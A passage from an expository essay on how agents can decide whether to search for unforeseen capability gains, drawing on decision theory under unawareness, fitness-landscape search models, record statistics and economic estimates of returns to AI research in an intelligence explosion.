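An agent that ignores surprises can remain wrong forever. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise without it. They value a day with the ritual and a sunrise at 9, and expect a day without the ritual to be dark and worth 0. So they perform the ritual, the sun rises, and they see nothing that contradicts their belief. Skipping the ritual once would reveal their mistake, but they don't skip it because they expect a worse day. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only observations that leave those beliefs unchanged.

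In the other example, a story from colonial India, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the number of snakes to fall. Local people breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and there are soon more than before. The governor expected a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. None of his beliefs can explain this, so he revises them and withdraws the bounty. He was as mistaken as the tribe and lost more in the short run, but he learned the truth because the action he thought best happened to test his belief.

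A system that has never searched for a large capability gain may be in the tribe's position. If it believes such searches are worthless, it will not start one, so its own experience will never show that the belief is wrong. The terms ξ and v\* can lead it to search anyway, but they don't guarantee that it will. Suppose the tribe expects no surprises from performing the ritual. Again ignoring later days, its members will skip the ritual only if ξ × v\* is more than 9, so with a 10% chance of a surprise they must value a paradigm shift at more than 90. If they don't, they stay in what Halpern and colleagues call an introspective steady state, in which the agent admits that it may be wrong but does nothing that would show whether it is.

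A wrong belief may also never lead to a surprise. In another example, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. It is sure that one side pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. Both actually pay off 50% of the time. Whenever the agent settles on one side, the results gradually convince it that the other is better, so it keeps switching forever. Every win and loss is possible under both of its models, so it never sees a result it would count as inexplicable.

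### Whether the values can be accurate

The main objection to these models is that u\*(x) and v\* represent an attitude to the unknown, and nothing in the theory ensures that this attitude is accurate. Karni and Vierø themselves describe u\*(x) as a measure of the fear or excitement that the prospect of a discovery inspires. Two patients may have read the same studies about the new drug and agree on every probability, yet one gives x a value of −1 and takes the old drug, while the other gives it 0.5 and takes the new one. Both can satisfy all seven conditions, so the theorem provides no grounds for criticising either.

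The theorem is also of little help to someone who has not yet made up their mind, because it derives the numbers from the agent's preferences. A system deciding whether to search for a new level of capability needs to use the numbers to reach a decision.

Savage's theory does not make an agent's ordinary probabilities accurate either, but experience can correct those. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of landing heads will see the error after enough tosses. The question is whether experience could correct ξ and v\* in a similar way.

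Past data could probably inform an estimate of ξ, the chance of a surprise. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an agent that samples objects one at a time without having any concept of them beforehand. Before anyone had heard of a platypus, nobody could have given a probability to "the third animal will be a platypus", but they could have given one to "the third animal will be of a kind we have not seen before" or "the third animal will be the same kind as the first". Schipper shows that if an agent treats all the draws alike and meets a few further conditions, the probability it gives to a novelty depends on how many draws it has made and how many of them were new. Two constants in the rule still reflect the agent's own opinions, but a long run without novelties lowers the estimate for anyone who uses it. Like Laplace's rule, this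 one works only if the next draw resembles the earlier ones. It also doesn't measure the value of a discovery, since a harmless beetle and a deadly virus each count as one new species.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices there is no acceptable value to find. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, is about people who decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like. Her argument runs roughly like this:

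1. To choose rationally on this basis, you have to give at least an approximate value to what having a child would be like for you.
2. Having a first child is unlike any earlier experience, so you cannot know what it is like until you have one.
3. If you don't know what it is like, you cannot know its value, even roughly.
4. So no value you assign is rationally acceptable, and you cannot choose rationally on this basis, whether you decide for or against.

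Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way. It is also personally transformative if it changes what you care about. She compares the prospective parent to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. She may guess that she will enjoy seeing red and be right, but Paul regards that as luck.

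Paul adds that the usual rules for choosing without probabilities don't help. Maximin, for example, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but you can't apply it without knowing how bad the outcomes are. Listing "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as the possible results of trying the Australian spread for the first time is not enough, because you still wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be. She assumes that the agent can list the relevant outcomes, so this problem differs from having an incomplete list.

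Her conclusion covers only choices that depend on what an experience will be like. It applies to a person considering a drug or an implant that would add a new sense, and perhaps to any agent whose goals might change along with its abilities. It does not apply to the puzzle-solving program, whose goal lets it value any new method by how many puzzles the method solves.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that you can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience. This seems right, because you can sometimes know how good something is without knowing what it is like. Suppose you learn that 80 out of 100 people with tastes like yours would pay five dollars to avoid a second bite of Vegemite. You still don't know how it tastes, but you have some evidence of how bad it is. Paul would answer that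 other people's reports can't convey the experience. That may be true, but the decision requires only a rough estimate of its value. The reply does depend on other people having had the experience, and the first person to acquire a new sense would have nobody to ask.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that Paul's examples involve a radical change. They interpret it as a growth in awareness: the prospective parent does not even know what the possible experiences are. But they deny that this makes a rational choice impossible. They call a generic attitude to the unknown, such as Karni and Vierø's, "a far last resort", and propose that the agent should ask how a more aware version of itself, with the same beliefs and preferences in other respects, would judge the outcome. If the agent is unsure, it should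 average over the possible answers:

present value = sum of (probability of each future judgement × the value given in that judgement)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your more aware self will value the unforeseen part of parenthood at +20, a 30% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of −30. Then you should value it now at 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. This calculation assumes that becoming more aware will change only how you value the outcomes, not their probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson have a more general principle for cases where the probabilities change too. If the experience might also change you in ways you would not endorse, they advise you to defer only to future selves you regard as more enlightened.

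This makes the value of the unknown a forecast, which can be wrong. Steele and Stefánsson suggest basing it on similar past decisions. Someone who has changed careers several times may have learned that the surprises are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. For environmental interventions, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin take the gloomier view that surprises are always bad. An agent that records how good or bad it expects surprises to be, then compares this with what happens, can find out whether it tends to be too hopeful or too fearful.

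For a large capability gain, there may be too few similar decisions for this to work well. In the example with options A and B, B was better only if a surprise was worth more than about 26.8. Suppose the agent has had 20 surprises, of which 19 were worth 5 each and one was worth 500. The average is 29.75, so it should choose B. Without the large surprise, the average is 5, and it should choose A by a wide margin. The decision then depends on whether the agent thinks something like the large surprise could happen again.

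## How design spaces are searched

The chance that a search finds something valuable depends partly on the method. Methods differ in how much knowledge of the design space they need, from almost none to a lot, and in how far they can move from designs that already work.

Blind variation with selection is the least demanding search method, requiring only a supply of variants and a test that separates better from worse. The searcher makes changes without knowing whether they will help, tests the results and keeps whatever does well. Biological evolution works this way, since mutations are random but organisms with harmful ones leave fewer offspring. Nobody has to describe a design before it appears, so the method can reach designs that nobody could have conceived beforehand, as evolution did when it produced human brains. But each step is usually small, because a large random change nearly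 always breaks a working design, so reaching a very different design takes a huge number of trials.

Local improvement means trying designs close to the current one and moving only to a better one, as a cook does by adding salt to a soup, tasting it and adding a little more. It requires a way to test designs, and it relies on similar designs performing similarly, so that a good design probably has better ones nearby. It tends to stop at a better version of what the searcher already has.

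A searcher with a model of the space can predict how a design will perform before building it. For example, engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge and reject versions that would fall down. This lets them pass over bad designs on the way to a distant good one, but only as far as the model stays accurate. The model doesn't help with designs it can't represent.

Recombination joins parts of existing designs. The parts must already do something useful and must fit together without stopping each other from working. A single step can produce a design very different from earlier ones, as when somebody first put an engine on a carriage. The result may do things that none of its parts could do alone, but it contains only parts that were already available.

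The immune system uses several of these methods in turn. It first recombines gene segments to reach a distant, rough design, then refines that design by local improvement. According to *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989), a mouse can assemble its antibody genes from ready-made segments in at least 50 million ways. During an infection, the cells whose antibodies roughly fit the invader multiply. Their antibody genes then mutate about a million times faster than normal, and cells with a better fit multiply faster still. After six to eight mutations, the antibodies typically bind about a thousand times more tightly than at the start.

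### Why local search gets stuck

Biologists often picture a design space as a landscape in which each point is a design and the point's height is how well that design works. Two designs are neighbours if they differ in one part. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model generates such landscapes. A design has N parts, and each part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The model draws these contributions at random between 0 and 1, and a design's height is their average.

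Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with three parts, each of which can be 0 or 1 and depends on both of the others (N = 3, K = 2):

| Design | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
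| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Suppose a local search starts at 001, with a height of 0.50. Its only better neighbour is 011, at 0.53, and the only better neighbour of 011 is 111, at 0.70. All the neighbours of 111 are worse, so the search stops there and never reaches 100, which has a height of 0.83 but is two changes away.

The trap exists because the parts interact. Switching the third part of 111 from 1 to 0 raises that part's own contribution from 0.5 to 0.6, but it lowers the other two from 0.7 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 0.7. If K were 0, each part would have one better state regardless of the others, so there would be a single peak, and a searcher could reach it from anywhere by improving one part at a time.

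The more the parts of a design interact, the more local peaks there are where a search can get stuck. With 16 parts there are 65,536 possible designs, and Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 local peaks when each part was affected by two others (K = 2) and 1,109 when each was affected by eight (K = 8). More interaction may also lower the peaks that a local search reaches. When K was 2, their average height stayed at about 0.70 whether the design had 8 parts or 96. When every part affected every other, it fell from 0.66 with 8 parts to 0.58 with 96, not much better than the average of 0.5 for designs picked at random.

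Foresight is one way out. Hovhannisian's *Breadth and depth of search on a technology landscape* treats it as search depth, or how many changes ahead the searcher looks. Ordinary local search has a depth of 1, and perfect foresight has a depth of N. A searcher at 111 who looks two changes ahead will see 100. But with 100 two-state parts, there are 4,950 designs two changes away, 161,700 three changes away and about 17 trillion ten changes away. Nobody can test trillions of designs, so looking far ahead requires a model that rules most of them out.

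### How quickly improvements become rarer

If every part affects every other, changing one part gives every part a new random contribution to the design's height, so that height carries no information about the heights of neighbouring designs. Kauffman and Levin (1987) analyse local search on such landscapes in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*.

If a design is better than half of all designs, about half of its neighbours are better than it is, because they are effectively a random sample. If the searcher moves to one of these better neighbours at random, the new design will on average rank halfway between the old one and the top, which makes it better than 75% of all designs. About a quarter of its neighbours are then better, and after another success the share is about an eighth. In general, if a design is better than a fraction r of all designs, the share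 of better neighbours is about 1 − r, and a successful step reduces it on average to (1 − r)/2. Each success therefore doubles the average number of attempts before the next one, as *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* also notes.

On a random landscape, a search that starts from the worst design and has 1,000 neighbours at each step will run out of better ones after about ten steps, because each step roughly halves the number of better neighbours and 1,000 halved ten times is about 1. This is an upper estimate, since it leaves out lucky steps that land near the top straight away. It is close to the six to eight mutations in antibodies, but that is weak evidence that antibody landscapes are random, because Kauffman and Weinberger fitted the same number of steps with a partly structured landscape, in which each part depends on about 40 others.

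Improvements run out much more slowly on a smooth landscape than on a rugged one. With 100 parts and K = 0, a random design has about 50 better neighbours, and each step uses up only one of them. Kruel's premise that further improvement keeps getting harder is true of both landscapes, but a system would benefit from knowing which one it is on before it stops searching.

Larger jumps avoid local traps but lose the benefit of structure. Kauffman and Levin compare this to walking in the Alps, where a spot one metre away is at nearly the same altitude but a spot 50 kilometres away could be at any altitude. In their simulations, a search that made one change at a time improved quickly, then almost stopped after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three changes at once kept finding improvements for longer, while those that made four or more were slower. They attribute this to a searcher wasting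 what it has learned when it finds a good hill and then jumps far away. They suggest ignoring the local structure early and exploiting it later. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) mentions a newer variant, the adaptive flight, which goes directly from one local peak to another.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method is better than any other. The theorem applies to methods that never test the same design twice, and the average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning scores to designs.

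Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible landscapes. A searcher who tries A, then B, then C finds a good design on the first attempt in four of them, on the second in two and on the third in one. In the remaining landscape, no design is good. Any other order gives the same numbers. Using earlier results to choose the next design doesn't help either, because learning that A is bad reveals nothing about B or C.

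Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that this would count against intelligent search only if people's problems were drawn at random from the set of all possible ones. Real problems resemble each other, and so do designs that work. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could get one from the other quite easily, although there was almost no chance of either arising from scratch in one step. Even the NK model has this structure when K is small. With K = 2, the highest peaks lie close together, so finding one is a clue to where the others are, and more starting points lead to them than to lower ones.

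The theorem still implies that if a search method does better than average on some landscapes, it must do worse on others, so its success depends on how well its assumptions fit the space. A system seeking a large capability gain can check those assumptions near designs it has already tried, but it has much less reason to trust them in parts of the space it has never visited.

### Searching without a goal

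A searcher can also go wrong by measuring progress as closeness to the goal. In 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards designs for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it on a simulated maze robot steered by a small neural network. An evolutionary program made random changes to the network and selected which versions to build on. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, while an otherwise identical version rewarded them for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished.

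The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, so scoring robots by their closeness to the goal favored a robot stuck in a dead end over one that was on the right path but still far away. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in only 3. A control that assigned rewards at random solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness was no more useful in this maze than rewarding robots at random.

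They then generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each, this time evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes, but every method did worse as the route to the goal got longer. None could reliably solve many mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 squares. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern in another set of mazes. In the hardest one, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and the goal-directed search in none.

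Novelty search needs some knowledge too, because somebody has to decide what counts as different. In the mazes, robots were compared by their final positions, which is a helpful choice when the task is to reach a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could count as new just by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-directed search.

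Lehman and Stanley found the same problem with goals on Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like from a set of random variations. Users arrived at recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly didn't look like those things, and users had kept them for other reasons. When researchers set the finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not effectively reproduce them. This is good evidence that useful intermediate designs may not resemble the final one, but weaker evidence that giving up goals is a good policy, because Picbreeder's users were happy with any attractive picture, and a system that needs one particular ability can't be so flexible.

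Since these experiments, researchers have often combined a measure of success with a store of varied designs. For example, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code and can start again from older versions. It did better on programming tests than a variant that always built on its latest version.

### Luck, evolution and engineering

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel accepts that intelligence has advantages over evolution: it can pursue a goal, think ahead, experiment directly, copy other people's solutions and jump over gaps in the landscape. An engineer stuck at 111 can change two parts at once and put up with a bad prototype in between. But he thinks that finding something nobody has thought of still takes luck, as it does in evolution.

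Kruel's two examples are altruism and flight. He considers altruism, which benefits the group and not just the individual, an ingenious product of evolution. But a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too, so altruism could have evolved in small steps. Flight is a better example. Kruel points out that aircraft still lack the energy efficiency and agility of birds and insects, and that even if engineers had every other part of a perfect artificial dragonfly, they could not make it outfly real ones. A reader replied that small things are stronger for their weight because of physics, not because their design is better. Aircraft also outperform birds on some measures, such as carrying 300 people across the Atlantic.

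Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though not in reply to Kruel. Engineers have often beaten evolution at particular tasks in a tiny fraction of the time. Wheels are faster than cheetahs, skyscrapers are taller than redwoods, and the Saturn V rocket outperforms a falcon. He cites a rough estimate that evolution went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before producing humans.

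That number is a poor count of trials, because hardly any of those organisms were attempts at a more intelligent design, and nobody counts the many ideas that engineers reject on paper. Yudkowsky adds that the true figure could be almost arbitrarily higher, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to count. Still, the gap between evolution and engineering is so wide that better counting is unlikely to close it. It seems clear that intelligent search usually needs far fewer trials, at least when the searcher knows what it is trying to improve.

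It is less clear that this applies to new ideas. The Saturn V was a huge jump in performance, but its engineers were searching with a good model, because Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation for a rocket's speed in 1903, more than 60 years before the Saturn V flew. Penicillin is closer to what Kruel has in mind. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect in 1928 because a mould had accidentally got into one of his dishes, and it took others years of deliberate work to make a drug from it. But one accident doesn't show how often new ideas depend on luck. Kruel asks how much of our knowledge came from luck but gives no figures, and Yudkowsky's examples don't show that either.

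Yudkowsky also argues that an AI might not need to be as clever as human engineers if it could make many more attempts. It could use each improvement in its next search, whereas evolution never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose better mutations. But he allows that this may not work below some threshold of intelligence, since mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice.

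In 2013 he judged that automated design was still far behind human design, which is no longer true everywhere. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests decide which ones to keep over many rounds, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Its builders did not have this method, but they could say exactly what counted as success before the search started. To search this way for an ability that nobody can describe yet, somebody would first have to find a way to test for it.

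## What the next improvement costs to find

Suppose a system has a test for what counts as better, and it keeps trying designs until one beats all earlier ones. Such a trial is called a record, and the number of trials until the next record measures the effort of finding the next improvement. In the simplest case, the system can forecast that number without knowing anything about the designs.

In this case the trials are independent, and their results come from a fixed probability distribution, with no ties. The best of the first n results is equally likely to be any one of them, so trial n has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The first trial always sets one, the tenth has a 10% chance and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. These chances add up to an average of about 7.5 records in the first 1,000 trials, but only about 6.9 more in the next 999,000.

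The wait for the next record follows from the same symmetry. After n trials, the next m contain no record exactly when the best of all n + m results is among the first n. The chance of that is

n / (n + m)

After 1,000 trials, the median wait for the next improvement is about 1,000 more trials. There is a 10% chance that the wait is no longer than about 111 trials and a 10% chance that it is longer than 9,000. This range is wide, but under these assumptions it will contain the true wait about 80% of the time, whatever the system is designing. This gives a calibrated forecast of how long the search will take, without requiring a description of the improvement.

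The mean wait is infinite. It equals the sum of the chances that the wait exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on trials, which is n/n + n/(n + 1) + n/(n + 2) + …, and these terms shrink too slowly for the sum to be finite. This happens because an early result may have been so lucky that almost nothing will beat it, and the number of trials alone is not enough to rule this out. The inequality for the puzzle-solving program used a single search cost c, which here has no finite average. Limiting the search makes the average finite. A system that stops after at most 9,000 more trials will make about 2,300 on average and succeed 90% of the time.

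### The size of the next improvement

How much better the next record will be depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that holds its rare, extreme values. It can't be worked out from the number of trials alone. The size of the improvement differs greatly among three kinds of tail.

With an exponential tail, the chance of a result above x is e^(−x/s), where s is a constant. If the current best is b, the chance that a new record beats it by more than y is e^(−(b + y)/s) divided by e^(−b/s), which is e^(−y/s). This chance does not depend on b, so the average gain from a new record is s however good the system already is.

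With a Pareto tail, the chance of a result above x is x^(−a), for x of at least 1. The chance that a new record is more than k times the old one, b, is then k^(−a), which again does not depend on b. The gain therefore grows in proportion to b, and averages b/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1.

If results are spread evenly up to a ceiling M, a new record lands on average halfway between the current best result, b, and M. Each record halves the remaining gap on average, so the gains shrink towards zero.

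Suppose the best result after 1,000 trials is 10, and each new trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating it:

| Tail | Average gain from the next record | Average number of trials to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, s = 1.45 | 1.45 | about 1,000,000 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 5 | 8,000 |
| Ceiling at 10.01 | 0.005 | never |

The wait for the next record is the same in every row, but the average gain differs by a factor of 1,000. The first 1,000 results can't show which row is correct, because all of them are 10 or less and any of these tails could follow the same distribution below 10. A statistician can fit a curve to the highest results and extend it, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape above 10.

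In this model, a system can forecast how long it will take to find an improvement of any size. To forecast how long it will take to find one of a given size, it must know the tail of the distribution of improvement sizes, which it also needs to forecast the payoff. Kruel's claim that a system cannot know what resources its search will take is therefore only partly right here.

### When the searcher improves too

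Some of what real searchers find makes them better at searching, most simply by making them faster. Over the long run, the total number of trials needed grows about 2.7-fold with each new record, so a searcher that becomes 2.7 times faster with each record will find them at a steady rate. With a smaller speedup, records become rarer, and with a larger one they come faster and faster.

A discovery can also improve the distribution that later trials draw from, because engineers usually start from the best existing design rather than a random one. If every trial has a 1% chance of improving the current design by 10%, however good that design is, then each doubling of performance takes about 730 trials, and constant effort yields steady exponential growth. Progress is much harder in a random landscape, where each success halves the chance of the next.

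Economists have used models like these to explain why growth has not sped up despite a large increase in research. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, notes that American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques from probability distributions, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

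A Pareto tail can explain this. The best of n results grows roughly as n^(1/a), where a is the tail exponent, so with a = 3 it takes eight times as many trials to double the best result. For technology to improve by a steady 2% a year, the total number of trials has to grow by about 6% a year. With an exponential tail, even exponential growth in trials would not produce steady percentage growth in technology, because each eightfold increase in trials adds the same amount to the best result, which is a smaller percentage each time. Kortum therefore needed the Pareto tail to get steady percentage growth.

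*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2023) shows that thinner tails suffice if the number of draws grows fast enough, and that combining old ideas could make it grow that fast. Each of N ingredients is either in or out of a recipe, so there are 2^N possible recipes, and one more ingredient doubles that number. In the exponential example above, doubling the number of draws raises the expected best result by about 1. Each new ingredient therefore adds about 1 to the expected quality of the best recipe, and if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, that quality does too.

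The difficulty is finding the best recipe. Jones remarks that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. A program that tested a billion recipes a second would need about 37 years to try every combination of 60 ingredients, and 73 years for 61. A searcher with a good model can reject most recipes without testing them. Without such a model, recombination provides plenty of good designs but leaves them as hard to find as before.

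### How research productivity has fallen

Whether ideas really do become more expensive is something economists can measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If 100 researchers keep a technology improving by 5% a year, and two decades later it takes 400 to get the same 5%, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Bloom and colleagues made this comparison for various industries, products and firms, including in computing, agriculture and medicine, and found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply.

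The study's best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it about every ten years.

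Some economists object to calling new improvements "harder" to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that about 25 doublings had made chips some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did, for about 18 times the effort. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity has soared. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on what a doubling is worth. The measure used by Bloom and colleagues is right for a system's forecast of cost if each doubling is worth the same to the system however many came before, but the objection is a good one if value rises in proportion to density.

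### Feeding the results back into research

A better AI can do some of the research that produces the next one, so AI research may differ from chip research, where more transistors do not by themselves mean more engineers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times the product's quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

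The standard model has the form

rate of improvement of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. The returns are r = λ/β. If effort stays constant and β is above 0, the percentage growth of A slows down. But suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling A doubles the effective workforce. Then E is proportional to A, and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1.

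When r is 2, doubling the research effort makes the software four times as good, which provides four times the workforce, more than enough for the next doubling of effort. When r is ½, the same doubling makes the workforce only about 1.4 times as large, which is too small for the next doubling, and the shortfall grows each round. The best of n draws from a fixed Pareto tail grows as n^(1/a), so r is 1/a. The tail with a = 3 gives an r of ⅓, and r exceeds 1 only if a is below 1, which makes the tail so heavy that its average is infinite. An r above 1 is more plausible where discoveries improve the search itself.

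In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical data, which makes r about 1.39, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next one takes 76% as long. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If r were exactly 1, nine doublings would take about 40 months. If λ were 0.62, making r about 0.61, they would take more than 12 years.

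Their λ is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the workforce would more than double the pace of research. Since researchers duplicate some of each other's work, λ should be at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. In this model, r alone determines whether an explosion happens, but its speed also depends on λ.

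r can be high even when research productivity is falling. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. Chip density doubled about 25 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so r for chips is around 6. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom and colleagues measure effort in money, which includes equipment as well as people, so these figures are higher than returns to labour alone. Still, chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, and feedback might have been explosive if they had been able to design their successors unaided.

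### Estimates for AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and output by software efficiency, which rises when a program reaches the same performance with less computing. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the intervals included values both below and above 1, with one running from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

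Ho and Whitfill say that papers are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use an important technique from computer vision, for example, and a count of language papers misses the work behind it. So they also used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96 when staff and computing grow together. But in a software-only explosion computing stays fixed, and they estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input. If AI can multiply only the remaining third, every estimate of r has to be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

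The estimates may also be too high or too low for other reasons. Some of the progress credited to better software may have been possible only because computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that research effort and software efficiency each grow about threefold a year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. On their figures, progress sustains its own acceleration only if one more index point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from models that had gained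 16 points since early 2025. Even if that is accurate, it is only about 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

That result is evidence against an explosion already being under way, but we can infer less from it about the next few years. The 9% is an average over a period in which the early models may hardly have helped, so the latest points could be worth much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which makes any estimate from older data doubtful.

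All these models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research an AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The objection is close to Kruel's distinction between small amplifications of intelligence and whole levels of it.

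Improving only capability or only efficiency is not enough for an explosion. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and humans did the remaining 20% at their old pace, research would go at most five times as fast. If AI learned to do every task but became no more efficient to run, the same computers would have to cover more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws the inputs at random from their ranges, an explosion follows in 49% of cases.

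The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate also vary more than those of any other input, by a factor of about ten.

### Computing power and time

AI researchers need computers for experiments, and a larger workforce doesn't supply them. How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. One formula that economists use for combining two inputs is

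research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing, L is labour, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. Start with K and L both at 1, so that output is 1, and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 32, which agrees with the roughly 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by the researcher Tom Davidson. But for ρ = −1 the limit is 2, for ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024, and for ρ of 0 or more there is no limit. Davidson quotes the research group Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

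Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that if they do, the limited data suggest a software-only explosion is impossible. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. If that holds generally, researchers will mostly find the less valuable improvements when they run experiments that use little computing.

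The time each improvement takes is a separate limit. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is impossible if each trip around the feedback loop, from one AI to its improved successor, takes some minimum time, however short, because only finitely many trips fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential. But a large training run can now take three months or more, so unless developers found ways to improve a model without retraining it, each run would have to deliver about six doublings for quality to double every two weeks.

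### Acceleration or diminishing returns

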